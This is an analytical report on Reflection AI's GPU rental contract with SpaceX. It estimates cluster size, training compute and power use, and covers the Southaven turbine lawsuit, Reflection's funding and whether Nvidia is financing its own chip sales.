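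The more serious problem is that customers haven't committed to stay long enough for even a one-year payback. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned Quiroz-Gutierrez that the 90-day exit could make the revenue temporary, and asked whether renting would be "a one-off thing" or a permanent part of the company. Customers are most likely to leave when compute is plentiful, and SpaceX would then have to rent machines that were no longer the newest to new customers at lower prices.

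Having so few customers makes this worse, because one tenant alone provided a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and would be hard to replace. SpaceX's customers also all depend on continued spending on AI. The analyst Craig Moffett argues, according to EconoTimes, that the boom will eventually need businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI products. EconoTimes also reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 and that AI will supply at most $3.6 trillion of it. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by then. Starlink's profits put SpaceX in a much stronger position than most of them, but a fall in rents would affect it too.

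SpaceX aims to reach an annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of 2026. Its chief financial officer told investors that cloud contracts and Cursor had made this achievable, Fortune reported. Musk said SpaceX would reach that figure "if we basically did nothing". Third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion is equivalent to $58 billion a year. Google's contract and the six-month agreements, which began in October, would raise that to about $83 billion. SpaceX would need another $17 billion a year from Starlink, Cursor, Grok, launches or new computing customers.

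The cost of expansion is also rising. S&P Global (2026) calculated that AI capital spending in the second quarter exceeded analysts' expectations by 47.5%. In October, Gerut cited forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending would rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Those forecasts cover the whole company, including Starlink and rockets, but AI already accounts for most of the spending. SpaceX would have to repay that debt on schedule even if tenants left on 90 days' notice.

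SpaceX's shares fell by as much as 11% after its second-quarter results, and The Next Web reported that the level of capital spending had worried investors. The shares rose more than 8% in late trading after the third-quarter results (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*), although SpaceX had spent even more on AI in the meantime. Investors evidently found the spending easier to accept because the company had made a profit.

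### Why the shares fell on the day of the deal

SpaceX's shares fell 16.4% to $154.60 on 22 June, the day the Reflection deal became public. The company lost more than $400 billion in market value, the second-largest one-day loss on record for any company, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in InvestmentNews' *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B wiping $300B off Musk’s fortune* (2026).

Borrowing appears to have been the main cause of the fall in SpaceX's share price. SpaceX had announced its first sale of investment-grade bonds that day, which Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Falls for Third Day, Erases $600 Billion in Market Value* (2026) described as part of an expected "massive borrowing spree" to pay for AI. Wealth Professional's *SpaceX loses nearly a quarter of its value in three trading days* cited Reuters' explanation that debt offerings can push down a share price because investors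 start to think about the interest and about why the company needs more money. Investors had reason to wonder why SpaceX needed more, since it had just raised nearly $86 billion by selling shares and, Quartz (2026) reported, held about $100.8 billion in cash on 19 June.

Other accounts add smaller causes for the fall in SpaceX's shares. InvestmentNews mentioned expectations of higher interest rates and a downgrade of SpaceX's environmental, social and governance rating. Financial News' *SpaceX Plunges for Third Straight Day on Bond Issuance* (2026) mentioned a temporary outage at X. The shares had fallen by 5% and 3.6% on the two previous trading days, before anyone reported the Reflection deal. They had risen very fast before that and were still well above their offer price of $135.

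None of these reports attributes the fall in SpaceX's shares to the Reflection contract. Asianet Newsable mentioned the two together only as a contrast, writing that the shares fell "even as" SpaceX signed another customer. The contract's full $6.3 billion is also less than 2% of the value that SpaceX lost that day. If anything, a new customer should have reassured investors worried about the cost of AI.

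SpaceX completed the bond sale four days later, raising $25 billion at an average interest rate of 5.855%, or nearly $1.5 billion in interest a year. Reflection's rent of $1.8 billion a year would cover that interest for as long as Reflection keeps renting and can pay.

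## How much computing does $150 million a month buy?

Reflection and SpaceX have not said how many GPUs the contract covers. Prices elsewhere in 2026 suggest about 18,000 to 20,000 GPUs, or as many as 39,000 if Reflection pays much less per GPU than Google does. Even the smaller cluster could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in about two months. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing than that.

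### The price per GPU-hour

Reflection's $150 million a month would pay for about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price or 39,000 at Anthropic's, based on those companies' larger contracts with SpaceX. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $8,360 per GPU each month. A month has about 730 hours, so that is roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour (one GPU used for one hour). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the 325,000 GPUs that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, or $3,850 per GPU each month and $5.30 per GPU-hour.

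The age of the chips probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic's machines include many H100s and H200s, which rent for far less than newer models. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked the prices that 75 cloud providers post for hourly rental without a commitment. In November 2026 the median was $5.45 per GPU-hour for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for the group that includes the H100 and H200. SpaceX's description of the Google contract does not name a chip model, but a supplier delivering 110,000 GPUs in autumn 2026 would most likely install recent ones.

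Anthropic's price is also less certain than Google's. Saleem divided the same monthly fee by 220,000 GPUs, the number in the original announcement, which gives $7.80 per GPU-hour. At that price, Reflection would get about 26,000 GPUs.

Contract length explains very little, because the two contracts last about equally long and have similar exit clauses. The extra hardware does not explain much either. Google's fee covers central processors, memory and other components as well as GPUs, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, but Anthropic also needs such parts to run its models.

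Timing may have mattered more. Google told reporters that it wanted "bridge capacity" because demand for its business AI product had exceeded its forecasts, and a buyer in that position has little room to bargain. Anthropic has reported a similar premium. Its $5 billion of short-term compute commitments in the third quarter of 2026 cost much more than similar compute under multi-year agreements, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's filing. SpaceX's fee for that quarter was $3.75 billion and may be most of the $5 billion. If so, even $5.30 was a high price for those chips.

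A market price for the GB300 would be a better guide, but Spheron, which rents out GPUs, found no public hourly rate for it in August 2026. The closest was CoreWeave's rate of $10.50 per GPU-hour for the GB200, the previous version. The GB200 is a reasonable substitute for a customer that mainly trains models. The GB300 has more memory and is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which mostly helps inference, but it performs 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed as the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

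| Source of the price | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs for $150 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract with SpaceX | $11.50 | about 18,000 |
| CoreWeave's GB200 rate, August 2026 | $10.50 | about 19,600 |
| Anthropic's contract, counting 220,000 GPUs | $7.80 | about 26,000 |
| Median for chips released since 2024, November 2026 | $5.45 | about 38,000 |
| Anthropic's contract, counting 325,000 GPUs | $5.30 | about 39,000 |

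The two highest prices are probably the most relevant, because Reflection rents some of the newest chips and signed in the same month as Google, with less bargaining power than Google had. Sarı's median is too low for GB300s because the group also includes the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. SpaceX might have given Reflection a discount for signing the longest of the three contracts, but Reflection can leave on 90 days' notice, so it has not committed to much in return. The best single estimate is therefore about 18,000 GPUs, though the true number could easily be several thousand higher.

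### How long would a large model take to train?

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 GPUs and rates each rack at 360 petaFLOPS (360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU. That rating assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Ordinary training cannot rely on this, so the useful maximum is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU.

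No training run reaches the maximum for long. GPUs wait for data from memory and from one another, and runs stop when parts fail. The share of the rated speed that a run achieves is its utilization, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large, well-run cluster. A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so the calculation is:

18,000 GPUs × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.63 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month

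At that rate, the cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months. The next table gives the time under other assumptions, including a run that uses only half of the smaller cluster.

| GPUs in the run | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 18,000 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 39,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Within these ranges, the number of GPUs affects these times more than utilization does, and is also less certain. Reflection could shorten all of them by training partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast on this chip.

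A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore enough to train a model of about 560 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, a token count in line with Reflection's plans. The rule counts only the parameters used for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total, so the complete model could be several times larger.

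This is enough computing for a model near the frontier. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

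Reflection would not necessarily get a model as good as Claude from the same number of operations. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it also has years of experience with large training runs, and Reflection was new to them.

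Kaplan's "most" also allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and took 3 × 10²⁶ as a hypothetical figure for Claude Fable 5.0. Reflection could do a run of that size, but it would occupy all 18,000 GB300s for more than six months at 40% utilization.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

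A laboratory needs far more computing than its final training runs use. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller models to compare data, designs and settings, and they discard most of the results. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Reflection has 18,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $320 million in rent. Half of what Anthropic spent in those six months would have paid for 14 such runs, even at that high price. Since most of Anthropic's models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, much of the research spending must have gone to work other than the final runs.

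Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computing. The model attempts each task many times, so this stage includes a lot of inference. Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model without more pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

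After a release, Reflection also needs GPUs to answer users' queries. It may need fewer than a closed lab with the same number of users, because anyone can run an open-weight model on other machines. Still, if Reflection used half of an 18,000-GPU cluster for large pre-training runs and the rest for other work, it could complete at most two or three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

The leading companies spend far more on computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI. Reflection's rent for the same quarter was $450 million, less than a twentieth of that. But that rent was slightly more than the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023, when it was already training frontier models.

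### Would buying the machines be cheaper?

Buying would probably be much cheaper than renting over the full term. A GB300 rack costs about $5 million, or $5.7 million once deployed, and between $240,000 and $410,000 a year to run, according to one estimate that IntuitionLabs collected. A cluster of 18,000 GPUs fills 250 racks, so it would cost about $1.4 billion to deploy. Reflection would pay that much in rent in nine and a half months.

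Nvidia does not publish a purchase price, so estimates vary widely. Spheron found analysts' estimates of $3.7 million to $6.5 million per rack, which would put the cluster at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion, or six to eleven months of rent. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) describes Epoch AI's model of the whole Memphis campus, which puts the capital cost at $48.7 billion for 670,000 AI chips, or about $73,000 each. At that rate, 18,000 chips would cost $1.3 billion, which is within the range of the analysts' estimates.

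If Reflection paid Anthropic's price instead, its 39,000 GPUs would cost about $3.1 billion to deploy, and the rent would take almost 21 months to reach that sum. The answer therefore depends mostly on the price per GPU-hour. By the same IntuitionLabs estimate, an owner that keeps its machines busy 80% to 90% of the time pays about $2.60 to $2.90 per GPU-hour. Google's price is about four times that, and Anthropic's is about twice.

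SpaceX claims that its AI investments pay for themselves within a year. These numbers also make that claim look plausible for GB300s at the Google price, as long as the customer stays.

Over 42 months, Reflection would pay $6.3 billion in rent for machines that would cost less than $1.8 billion to deploy and run. The comparison overstates the savings from buying, because a buyer would also need a site with enough electricity, staff to operate it and loans at the rates lenders would offer a startup. Renting is cheaper only if Reflection leaves within about ten months. After that, Reflection would be paying extra for the speed and flexibility of renting.

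### How much electricity does the cluster use?

Each GB300 GPU is rated at 1,400 watts, so 18,000 of them need about 25 megawatts and 39,000 need about 55. Central processors and networking equipment add to this. Epoch AI estimates that the Memphis campus has 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment for 670,000 chips, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Reflection's cluster would draw about 35 megawatts with 18,000 GPUs or 75 with 39,000, not counting cooling.

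SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) gives SpaceX's capacity at the end of June as 1.4 gigawatts. Reflection's share is therefore about 2.5%, or a little over 5% with the larger cluster.

Estimating the cluster's size from revenue per megawatt gives a very different answer. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, Reflection's $1.8 billion a year would pay for 150 to 180 megawatts and perhaps 80,000 to 90,000 GPUs. But Reflection would then be paying less than $3 per GPU-hour, hardly more than the cost of owning the machines, and SpaceX had no reason to accept so little when others were paying it much more. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how expensive SpaceX's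 machines are than of how many Reflection has.

Reflection's share of SpaceX's computing capacity will shrink if SpaceX builds what it plans. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and reported that SpaceX had raised its plan for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts. They think this is possible and say they have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. Even part of that new supply could lower the price of renting computing power.

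### The gas turbines in Southaven

Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, depends on a power plant that SpaceX's AI subsidiary, xAI, assembled across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The local grid could not supply enough electricity as soon as xAI wanted it, Gaffney reported, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By July 2026 Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. The plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. Reflection's 35 megawatts would supply about 28,000 homes.

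The legal dispute is about whether xAI needed air permits before it installed the turbines. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company it did not. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed. In April 2026 it sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private groups take polluters to court.

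*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that the companies installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a later figure of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These emissions figures are allegations. The increase roughly matches the growth of the plant, whose capacity in July was more than three times the figure in the complaint.

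In June, days after SpaceX's share sale, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, arguing that shutting off the power for Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official testified in writing that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The judge refused the request on 19 October (Hotty Toddy News Services, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). The Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

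On 30 October the same judge, Debra M. Brown, also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, and that the state regulator's contrary opinion does not bind the court. She also rejected the argument that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) pointed out that the ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether xAI broke the law. But the ruling removes one of the company's main defenses. Its other main defense, that the turbines were temporary, weakens over time, because any that arrived in August 2025 and are still there have now exceeded the 12 months the regulator envisaged.

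The NAACP wants pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 27 turbines in the complaint and imposed the maximum, SpaceX would owe $3.4 million a day, or about $100 million a month. SpaceX could afford that amount, which is two-thirds of what Reflection pays each month.

An order to stop or limit the turbines would be more serious for Reflection. SpaceX would have to find other electricity or turn off some machines at Colossus 2, which Reflection shares with Grok. The Justice Department has told the court that Grok's power supply is a matter of national security. Reflection has no comparable claim, so it could lose capacity before Grok does unless its contract guarantees service.

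## How can Reflection pay, and is Nvidia financing its own sales?

Reflection had raised about $4.6 billion by the time it signed with SpaceX. Even if it had spent none of that, the money would cover only 31 months of the 42-month contract. The company does not publish its revenue, and the largest project in its business plan, a data center in South Korea, may not open until after the contract ends. Reflection will probably need more investment or a buyer to stay at Colossus 2 through 2029.

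Nvidia may be partly financing its own sales. It has put about $800 million into Reflection and makes the chips that Reflection rents, so some of its investment can return to it as sales. But $800 million would pay the rent for only a little over five months, and other investors have supplied most of Reflection's money.

### Who has invested in Reflection?

Turing Post (2026), a newsletter about AI, lists four funding rounds for Reflection. The table combines the amounts from that list with investors named by other sources. The last two valuations each include the money raised in that round.

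| Round | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, disclosed March 2025 | $25 million | not disclosed | Sequoia, CRV |
| Series A, disclosed March 2025 | $105 million | about $545 million | Lightspeed, Sequoia, CRV, Databricks Ventures, Reid Hoffman and others |
| Series B, October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Nvidia, Sequoia, Lightspeed, GIC, Disruptive, 1789 Capital, Citi, Eric Schmidt and others |
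| Series C, April 2026 | $2.5 billion | $27.5 billion | Nvidia, JPMorgan, Sequoia, Lightspeed, B Capital |

The four rounds add up to $4.63 billion, which matches the total from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Some of the investors have political connections. Donald Trump Jr., for example, is a partner at 1789 Capital. The Trump administration hopes that Reflection will compete with cheap Chinese models.

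News reports disagree about whether the last round had closed by June. In late March, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown* (Poddar, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Reflection was still in talks. On 23 April, Laskin told CNBC that the round had closed at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money, according to *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (Riley, 2026). Two months later, The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report that Reflection was raising money at a $25 billion valuation.

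The round had almost certainly closed. *Series C activity*, a list of investments in the newsletter postround, dates it to 22 April, and Reflection AI's website links to Laskin's interview. The Next Web probably relied on a Bloomberg report from before the closing, since the valuation is identical. Reflection may also have begun seeking more money by June. The amount raised is less certain than the closing, because Laskin confirmed the valuation, while Turing Post marks the $2.5 billion as "reported".

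On 10 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to make a larger investment in Reflection or buy the company. After Reflection released its model's weights on 16 October, Turing Post noted that the talks had not produced a completed deal.

### How many months of rent does the money cover?

Reflection does not publish how much cash it has, but its funding sets an upper limit. The table shows how many months that money would last from 1 July 2026 at three levels of spending. The middle column adds Reflection's contract with the cloud company Nebius, which costs about $24 million a month if the payments are spread evenly. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts Reflection's compute spending at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, and the last column uses the higher figure.

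| Money available on 1 July 2026 | SpaceX rent only, $150 million a month | SpaceX and Nebius, $174 million a month | $250 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything raised, $4.63 billion | 31 months | 27 months | 19 months |
| The April 2026 round only, $2.5 billion | 17 months | 14 months | 10 months |

The true figure probably lies between the two rows. Reflection had already secured a computing cluster by October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*, so it must have spent some of its earlier funding before it moved into Colossus 2. It also has researchers to pay. If Reflection received no new money and had no other costs after June 2026, the SpaceX rent would use up its cash between late 2027 and early 2029.

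The full SpaceX and Nebius contracts total at least $7.3 billion, $2.7 billion more than Reflection had ever raised. But Reflection can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, so it does not have to pay the full amount. The more likely danger is that investors lose interest and Reflection has to give up most of its computers.

FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's total funding in 2028 is $13.5 billion, which would require raising another $8.9 billion. The median alone is a weak guide because the forecast ranges from $4.9 billion, barely above the current total, to $40 billion at the 90th percentile. In the low scenario, Reflection's first major model disappoints, new investors stay away and the company uses its exit clause.

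### What does Reflection sell?

Reflection's first product, a coding tool called Asimov, cannot pay for this much computing. Sacra reports that Asimov costs companies $15,000 to $25,000 a year per user, and that most customers start with 5 to 20 engineers. Even at the highest price, Reflection would need 72,000 users to cover the annual SpaceX rent. When Turing Post tried to sign up in March 2026, it found a waiting list that visitors could not join.

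Reflection gives away the weights of its new model, Beam, and in the autumn it offered free online access with daily limits. Its license lets other companies run the model and charge for it. Reflection therefore has to earn money from services such as adapting the model to a customer's data, installing it on the customer's machines and keeping it running.

Reflection's website lists news from May 2026 of an agreement with the Pentagon and a role in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to use AI in science. It also lists an announcement by the computer maker Dell. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) mentions deals with several government agencies. None of these sources gives a contract value, so they are evidence of customer interest but not of Reflection's ability to pay $1.8 billion a year.

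A larger part of the plan is to build "AI factories", private AI systems that a company or country controls itself. Governments often call this "sovereign AI". Turing Post cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would reach $80 billion in 2026. Reflection's rent equals a little over 2% of that. But Turing Post expects most of the money to go first to infrastructure and installation, and less to companies that supply only the model. That may be one reason Reflection wants to supply complete systems.

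### The Korean AI factory

The main example is a partnership with Shinsegae, a South Korean retail group. On 16 March 2026, the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not binding, to build a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea. *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it would be the country's largest AI data center and that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the signing. The site would be roughly seven times as large as Reflection's cluster in Memphis, which probably uses about 35 megawatts.

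The project is also very large for a company of Reflection's size. Digital Today, a Korean news site, puts the investment at 10 trillion won at least, and FutureSearch puts it at about $6.7 billion, slightly more than the SpaceX contract.

It is unclear how much of that Reflection would have to pay. According to w.media's *Shinsegae Group joins hands with Reflection AI to build sovereign AI factory*, Shinsegae is responsible for the site, electricity, permits and financing, while Reflection provides chips, models and engineering. Under that arrangement, Reflection could earn fees without much capital of its own. But the Wall Street Journal headline on Reflection's website says the startup is "to Spend Billions" on the project. Chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center. If Reflection has to buy them, the Korean project will increase the company's need for cash for years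 before bringing any in.

The companies planned to form a joint venture by the end of 2026 and start construction before 2030, Digital Today reported, but the SpaceX contract ends in December 2029. The finished data center cannot help pay for the SpaceX contract unless they build it well before 2030. Reflection could still collect fees for design work or for developing Korean-language models. It is also unclear whether Shinsegae, whose main business is retail, will complete the project. BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* called it a "big gamble" by the group's chairman, Chung Yong-jin.

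Reflection will also have competition in South Korea. In July, Nvidia (2026) announced plans with the Korean internet company Naver to expand an AI data center that Naver operates in Sejong to 200 megawatts. Nvidia, which is also an investor in Reflection, plans to invest $1 billion in Naver.

### Why did Reflection sign with Nebius?

Reflection added a second GPU supplier three weeks after the SpaceX deal became public. On 14 July 2026, it announced a contract worth more than $1 billion with Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, and Nebius confirmed the deal. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contract runs through 2029 and covers GB300s, the same type of system Reflection rents from SpaceX.

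Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* (2026) quoted Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, as saying the additional compute would let the company "continue to build and train frontier AI models at scale". That suggests Reflection needed more capacity than SpaceX was supplying. Reflection was also preparing to release Beam and would need machines to serve users while it trained the next model.

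A second supplier also gives Reflection some protection if SpaceX ends its contract. Using the same chips at both sites makes it easier to move software between them, and Nebius, unlike SpaceX, does not have a well-known language model that competes with Reflection's. But $24 million would rent only around 2,900 GPUs at Google's price of about $8,360 per GPU each month, or about 6,300 at Anthropic's lower price, compared with 18,000 at Colossus 2. Reflection could keep smaller experiments and some users on Nebius, but it would have to look elsewhere for a large training run.

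Both contracts use Nvidia chips, so the second supplier makes Reflection less dependent on SpaceX but not on Nvidia. Reflection has made no visible attempt to train on Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs, the main alternatives. Nvidia is also Reflection's largest known source of capital, which may have affected that choice, although most AI developers without their own chips also use Nvidia's.

### Where does Nvidia's money go?

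The money can travel in a loop:

1. Nvidia put about $800 million into Reflection as part of the $2 billion round in October 2025.
2. Reflection began paying SpaceX the full rent of $150 million a month in July 2026.
3. SpaceX buys Nvidia systems for its data centers. It does not publish how much of its AI capital spending, $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, goes to Nvidia.

Nvidia's $800 million would cover five and a third months of rent, so it would have run out around 10 December 2026 if Reflection had spent it on nothing else. The investment equals about 13% of the $6.3 billion contract and 17% of all the money Reflection has raised. Reflection does not keep each investor's cash separate, so a fair way to estimate Nvidia's part of the rent is to apply that 17% to each monthly payment, which gives about $26 million.

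The 17% could be too low. The postround newsletter names Nvidia among the investors in the April 2026 round, but the Financial Times gave Nvidia's total investment as $800 million in October. Particle.news' *Nvidia-Backed Reflection AI Seeks $2.5 Billion at $25 Billion Valuation* had reported the same amount in March, before that round closed. Either Nvidia added very little in April or the Financial Times' figure was out of date.

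The loop looks more important when Nvidia's investment is compared with the price of the machines. The cluster of 18,000 GB300s that Reflection now rents would cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion to buy, so Nvidia's investment in Reflection equals between half and nine-tenths of the purchase price. Companies that assemble the racks take part of that price, so the investment would be an even larger share of Nvidia's own sales.

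But SpaceX had bought these machines before Reflection agreed to rent them, so the rent cannot have caused that purchase. It can only help pay for later purchases, and only slightly, since the $450 million Reflection paid SpaceX in the third quarter was less than 3% of what SpaceX spent on AI assets in those three months. Without Reflection, SpaceX would probably have bought about as many Nvidia chips and rented these machines to another customer.

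Nvidia also has financial ties to Reflection's suppliers. In January 2026, xAI named Nvidia as a strategic investor in its $20 billion funding round. SpaceX bought xAI a month later and gave xAI's investors SpaceX shares, though it is unclear how many Nvidia still holds. 卜 reports in *黄仁勋要“亲自下场”？*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Nvidia has also invested in Nebius, but does not give an amount. Nvidia has thus invested in Reflection and both suppliers, and it sells the chips to the suppliers.

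Particle.news reported that Nvidia was also steering potential customers to Reflection, including foreign governments that want their own AI systems. Those customers would need GPUs. The Korean AI factory, for example, would use Nvidia's. Even if Nvidia never earned a return on its Reflection shares, Reflection could help it sell chips to governments that would otherwise have bought AI services from OpenAI or Google, which has its own chips.

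### Is this circular financing?

The arrangement is circular in the basic sense that Nvidia invests in Reflection, which then spends money, directly or indirectly, on Nvidia's products. Axios wrote that Nvidia was helping to fund its next generation of customers. It is harder to tell whether the arrangement creates sales that would not otherwise exist and that will disappear when the investment stops.

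Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $100 million of revenue, although no outside customer has paid it anything. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares. If the startup succeeds, this may be a very good trade. But anyone who uses the chipmaker's revenue to judge demand for AI will overestimate that demand, and may build factories or data centers based on that estimate.

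Reflection's case is much weaker than that, since investors other than Nvidia supplied about 83% of its money. Critics can reply that the others may have invested because Nvidia did. Nvidia led the October 2025 round, according to a Reuters story published by WDEZ, and its participation signaled to other investors that the startup would be able to get chips and introductions. Nvidia's influence on Reflection's spending could therefore be much larger than its 17% share of the funding implies, though there is no good way to measure it.

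Nvidia has also gained from the rise in Reflection's valuation. If it paid the same price per share as the other investors in October 2025, its $800 million bought 10% of the company. At the price investors paid in April 2026, that stake was worth about $2.5 billion. The gain is only on paper and depends on other investors continuing to believe that Reflection can afford the chips it needs.

Suppliers often finance their customers. Aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes, and car companies lend to people who buy their cars. This works well when customers earn enough to pay. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telecommunications equipment lent heavily to new network companies that bought their products. Many of those customers failed a few years later, and the lenders lost both the loans and the future sales. Nvidia instead bought shares in Reflection, so Reflection has nothing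 to repay, and Nvidia can lose no more on the investment than it put in.

Reflection has also put the chips to use. According to Riley, it trained Beam on the GB300s at Colossus 2, so they were not bought just to raise a sales figure and left idle. But this use does not prove lasting demand. Training a model that users can download free is an expense, and investors are covering it until Reflection finds paying customers.

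Nvidia's plan with Naver is similar. Alongside Nvidia's $1 billion, the investment firm Brookfield may provide up to $9 billion, and Naver is to pay for the rest. If Brookfield invests the full amount, most of the money will come from companies that do not make chips and have their own reasons to check whether the project will earn a return. But Brookfield's agreement is not yet binding, and Nvidia announced the whole expansion as a proposal.

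Based on the available numbers, Nvidia is helping to finance its own sales through Reflection, but only to a small extent. The criticism would be much stronger if Nvidia had required Reflection to use its chips, had promised to cover the rent or were to supply most of the next funding round, but the terms of its investment are not public. Reflection's revenue would be even better evidence. The critics would be right if Reflection still depended on Nvidia in 2028, but it would hardly matter who had financed the early years if customers without ties to Nvidia paid for most of its computing.

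It would also help to know what SpaceX could charge another tenant for the same machines. If a tenant without Nvidia's money would pay $150 million a month, then demand for the machines does not depend on Reflection. SpaceX would probably have found such a tenant in 2026, when Anthropic and Google were paying high prices for quick access. It might not find one if investors became less willing to fund AI.

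### What happens if one of the companies fails?

The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies were borrowing more and becoming more closely tied to lenders and to one another. It considered their share prices stretched and said that if those prices fell sharply, losses on loans to the companies could threaten the wider financial system. Large cloud companies had turned to selling large amounts of bonds that year to help pay for data centers.

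The Reflection deal is a small example of such ties, with Nvidia in several roles at once. But losses on loans were central to the Bank's warning, and Reflection's announced funding rounds were sales of shares. If Reflection failed, its shareholders would lose up to $4.6 billion without any bank having to write off a loan. FutureSearch thinks Reflection may later borrow against its computing, which would make a failure more dangerous.

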